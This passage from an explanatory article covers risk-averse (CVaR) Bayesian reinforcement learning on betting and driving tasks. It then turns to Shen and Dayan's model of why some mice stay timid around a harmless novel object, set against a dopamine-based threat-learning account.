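| Driving | CVaR at α = 0.2 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Driving | CVaR at α = 0.03 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

At α = 0.03, the betting agent almost always ended with its starting 10. It avoided ruin by hardly betting, so it learned almost nothing about its odds.

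Another planner replaced the beliefs with their average, and its CVaR at α = 0.03 was 0. Under the prior, the chance of winning a bet averages 10/11. If this were the true chance in every episode, the agent would lose its first two bets in only 0.8 per cent of episodes, too few to dominate the worst 3 per cent. But one loss is strong evidence of a bad game and lowers the expected chance of winning the next bet to 45 per cent. The real probability of losing the first two bets is therefore 5 per cent, so a cautious agent that ignores its own uncertainty can badly underestimate the chance of a run of losses.

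The tree search took about 18 seconds per betting episode at α = 0.03, while a more exhaustive method took over two hours to compute its policy. In the driving task at α = 0.03, a policy gradient agent had a slightly higher CVaR than the tree search. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that the search would be hard to extend to larger problems.

### Caution about ignorance alone

An agent can also apply a risk measure to its beliefs while averaging over chance as usual. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) prove that doing this with CVaR makes the agent underestimate a policy's value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as it learns.

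The penalty for ignorance fades only if the agent keeps collecting data. Suppose B has its original 0.1 chance of a loss, and the agent has seen losses in about that proportion. After N tries, its estimate of B's mean is 7, with a standard error of 9/√N. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of its beliefs about the mean is roughly 7 − 18.5/√N. After 100 tries this CVaR is 5.1, so the agent correctly prefers B to A. After 16 tries it is only 2.4, so the agent chooses A, collects no more data on B, and never improves its estimate.

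Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, address this by making the agent more optimistic over time. The agent scores each action by a quantile of its beliefs about the action's value. The quantile starts low and gradually rises, especially for actions the agent has seldom tried. They prove that the agent's regret, averaged over the prior, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. This schedule suits problems where the eventual goal is a high mean return and caution is needed only while the agent's estimates are unreliable.

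### Mice and a strange object

The risk of giving up too early also appears in animals. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) put an unfamiliar object in an open arena and filmed 26 mice that were free to approach or avoid it. The object neither harmed nor rewarded them. In the first ten minutes, every mouse made approaches with its nose towards the object and its tail behind. Some mice later exposed their tails as they investigated, but others never did. The mice that spent the most time near the object on the first day also tended to do so on later days.

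Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, explain these differences with a model that combines learning about danger, a reward for exploring and a CVaR objective. They call the tail-behind visits cautious and the tail-exposed visits confident, and divide the mice into three groups:

| Group | Number of mice | Behaviour | Fitted prior about danger | Fitted α |
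|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Became confident, then spent less time at the object | Danger grows slowly during a visit, and experience easily changes the belief | Higher |
| Intermediate | 5 | Became confident and kept spending about as much time there | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Timid | 9 | Stayed cautious | Danger grows steeply, and experience hardly changes the belief | Lower |

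### What the model mouse believes

The model mouse can stay in a safe nest or visit the object for two, three or four turns. Before each visit, it chooses to be cautious or confident. A confident visit brings more reward from exploring, but the mouse is more likely to die if a predator detects it. No predator exists, so the danger is only in the mouse's beliefs.

The believed chance of detection is called the *hazard*, and it rises the longer the mouse stays:

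h_t = h_{t−1} + (1 − h_{t−1}) θ_t

Here h_t is the hazard at turn t of a visit, and θ_t is the extra danger that turn t adds. The first turn adds none. The hazard resets when the mouse returns to the nest, so several short visits seem safer than one long one. This explains why the mice keep retreating and coming back.

The spread of the prior for each θ_t determines how quickly the mouse learns. Suppose two mice start with a mean of 0.25 for θ₂, but one has a standard deviation of 0.19 and the other 0.04. After ten uneventful two-turn visits, the first mouse's mean falls to 0.07, but the second's falls only to 0.23. The fitted means for θ₂ were similar, at 0.22 for brave mice and 0.28 for timid ones. The groups differed more in the spread of their priors and in how dangerous they expected the third and fourth turns to be.

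The reward for exploring comes from a pool G, which shrinks when the mouse is at the object and refills at a steady rate f:

next G = min( (1 − ω)G + f, G₀ )

The pool represents the mouse's curiosity. G₀ is its full size, and ω is the share the mouse uses up in one turn. A confident turn uses slightly more than a cautious one. The parameter f represents the mouse's forgetting, or its belief that the object may have changed. Mice with a larger fitted G₀ kept visiting frequently for longer, and those with a higher f returned more often afterwards.

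The mouse plans its visits using nested CVaR, which Shen and Dayan chose because it takes less computation. In the dual form, nested CVaR gives the adversary a new budget for distorting probabilities at every step. Gagne and Dayan (2021) note in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* that this can make nested CVaR much more conservative than static CVaR. Suppose a mouse believes it has a 0.1 chance of being detected and a 0.3 chance of dying if detected. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double both probabilities, so the mouse plans as if its chance of dying were 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 instead of 0.03.

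Each model mouse has nine adjustable parameters: six for the hazard prior, plus α, G₀ and f. To fit them, Shen and Dayan simulated the model with many sets of values and kept the sets that best matched each real mouse's behaviour. They compared only four or five numbers per mouse, such as the average length of its visits and when it became confident, so very different parameter values can fit the same mouse.

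### Self-censoring

The model offers an explanation of why some mice remain timid around a harmless object. A timid mouse expects long visits to be dangerous, so it makes only short, cautious ones. Nothing happens to it, but its prior is so firm that each safe visit changes its beliefs very little. Meanwhile its curiosity declines until the remaining reward for exploring no longer outweighs the danger it expects, and the mouse spends most of its time in the nest. Shen and Dayan call this *self-censoring*, because the mouse's own choices prevent it from collecting the evidence that would reduce its fear.

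Short visits also give the mouse no information about the danger of later turns. A safe two-turn visit lowers its estimate of θ₂ but leaves its estimate of θ₃ unchanged. If the mouse believes that the third turn adds a danger of 0.3, its hazard for a three-turn visit stays at or above 0.3, however many two-turn visits it makes.

Self-censoring differs from the betting agent's refusal to bet because timid mice keep coming back. As the pool refills, another visit becomes worthwhile and gives them a little more evidence. The model therefore predicts that even the most timid mice will eventually approach confidently, although this could take a very long time. The experiment ended too soon to test this prediction.

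A brave mouse overcomes its fear of the object because its beliefs change before its curiosity runs out. A few short visits reduce its fear enough for it to make a longer one, from which it learns more. Once it has used up most of its curiosity, it also visits less, but by then it no longer fears the object and has lost interest in it.

Akiti and colleagues also tested nine mice with a familiar object in an arena where they did not expect it. Shen and Dayan's analysis classed eight of the nine as brave and one as intermediate. Compared with brave mice that met a new object, the eight were less curious, and their priors were less fearful and more certain, as one would expect from earlier experience with the object. They also had a higher fitted α, which is harder to explain if risk aversion is a stable trait.

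### Fear or risk aversion?

The odd result for α may come from the main weakness of the analysis. A mouse can be timid because it believes the object is very dangerous or because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and these data cannot separate the two causes. The mouse in the earlier example, with α = 0.5 and a believed detection chance of 0.1, gives death a weight of 0.12. A risk-neutral mouse with a believed detection chance of 0.4 gives it the same weight, since 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

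Shen and Dayan found this trade-off in the fits for every mouse, where a lower α went with a less fearful prior. They could also reproduce the full range of behaviour equally well with α fixed at 1, by changing only the priors. But if all the mice had the same prior and differed only in α, the model could not produce some observed patterns, such as cautious two-turn visits followed by confident visits that never lasted more than three turns. The data therefore support differences in what the mice expected, but they give no clear evidence that the mice were risk-averse in the CVaR sense.

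In principle, experience should separate the two causes, because the influence of a prior fades as evidence accumulates while risk aversion continues to affect choices. But this works only if some danger remains. With a harmless object, the believed chance of detection approaches zero for both mice in the example, so doubling it has less and less effect. If the real chance of detection were 0.05 and both mice had learned it, the risk-neutral mouse would give death a weight of 0.015 and the mouse with α = 0.5 would give it a weight of 0.06.

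In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Shen and Dayan suggest that separating the causes would take a series of environments. They had expected one experiment to be enough, but it is hard to convince an animal that a single environment will never change. Forcing timid mice to stay near the object would test another part of the model, which predicts that the mice would lose their fear sooner. Shen and Dayan also ask whether mice would visit the object less after something bad happened to them there, as the model predicts.

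The editors of *eLife* call Shen and Dayan's results convincing given their assumptions, but some of those assumptions conflict with the data. In the model, visits can only get longer and less frequent over time, whereas a few mice made shorter visits later. The model also treats cautious and confident visits as equally easy to detect. Shen and Dayan did not compare it with another model, because they knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration and the earlier account of the same mice covers fewer features of their behaviour.

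### A simpler account of the same mice

In that earlier account by Akiti and colleagues, the mouse learns to predict threat from experience, much as a simple reinforcement-learning agent learns to predict reward. It doesn't plan ahead or use a risk measure. A new object starts with a positive threat value, which depends on how strongly it stands out to the senses. During the first visits, this value spreads back to the moments before the mouse reaches the object, so the mouse becomes more afraid of approaching. With further harmless visits, the predicted threat falls towards zero. But if it first rises above a fixed threshold, the mouse stays away and stops learning.

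Both models attribute lasting fear to a lack of further experience, but they differ on why the mouse withdraws. In Akiti and colleagues' model, early visits increase the fear until the mouse stops visiting. In Shen and Dayan's, every visit reduces the fear, and the mouse withdraws because its curiosity fades faster than its fear. Only the second model explains why timid mice still return occasionally, and it also covers how long and how often the mice visit.

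The simpler model has more direct neural evidence. Akiti and colleagues measured the release of dopamine, a chemical signal, in a region called the tail of the striatum. Mice with stronger dopamine responses to the object spent less time near it and took longer to expose their tails. In another group of mice, the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this region. Those mice spent more time near a new object and approached it more often with their tails exposed.

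The two accounts may be compatible. Shen and Dayan suggest that dopamine in this region could set the mouse's prior about danger or the cost it attaches to a threat. They also accept that a mouse need not calculate probabilities during a visit. Experience or evolution could have given it habits that produce the same behaviour.
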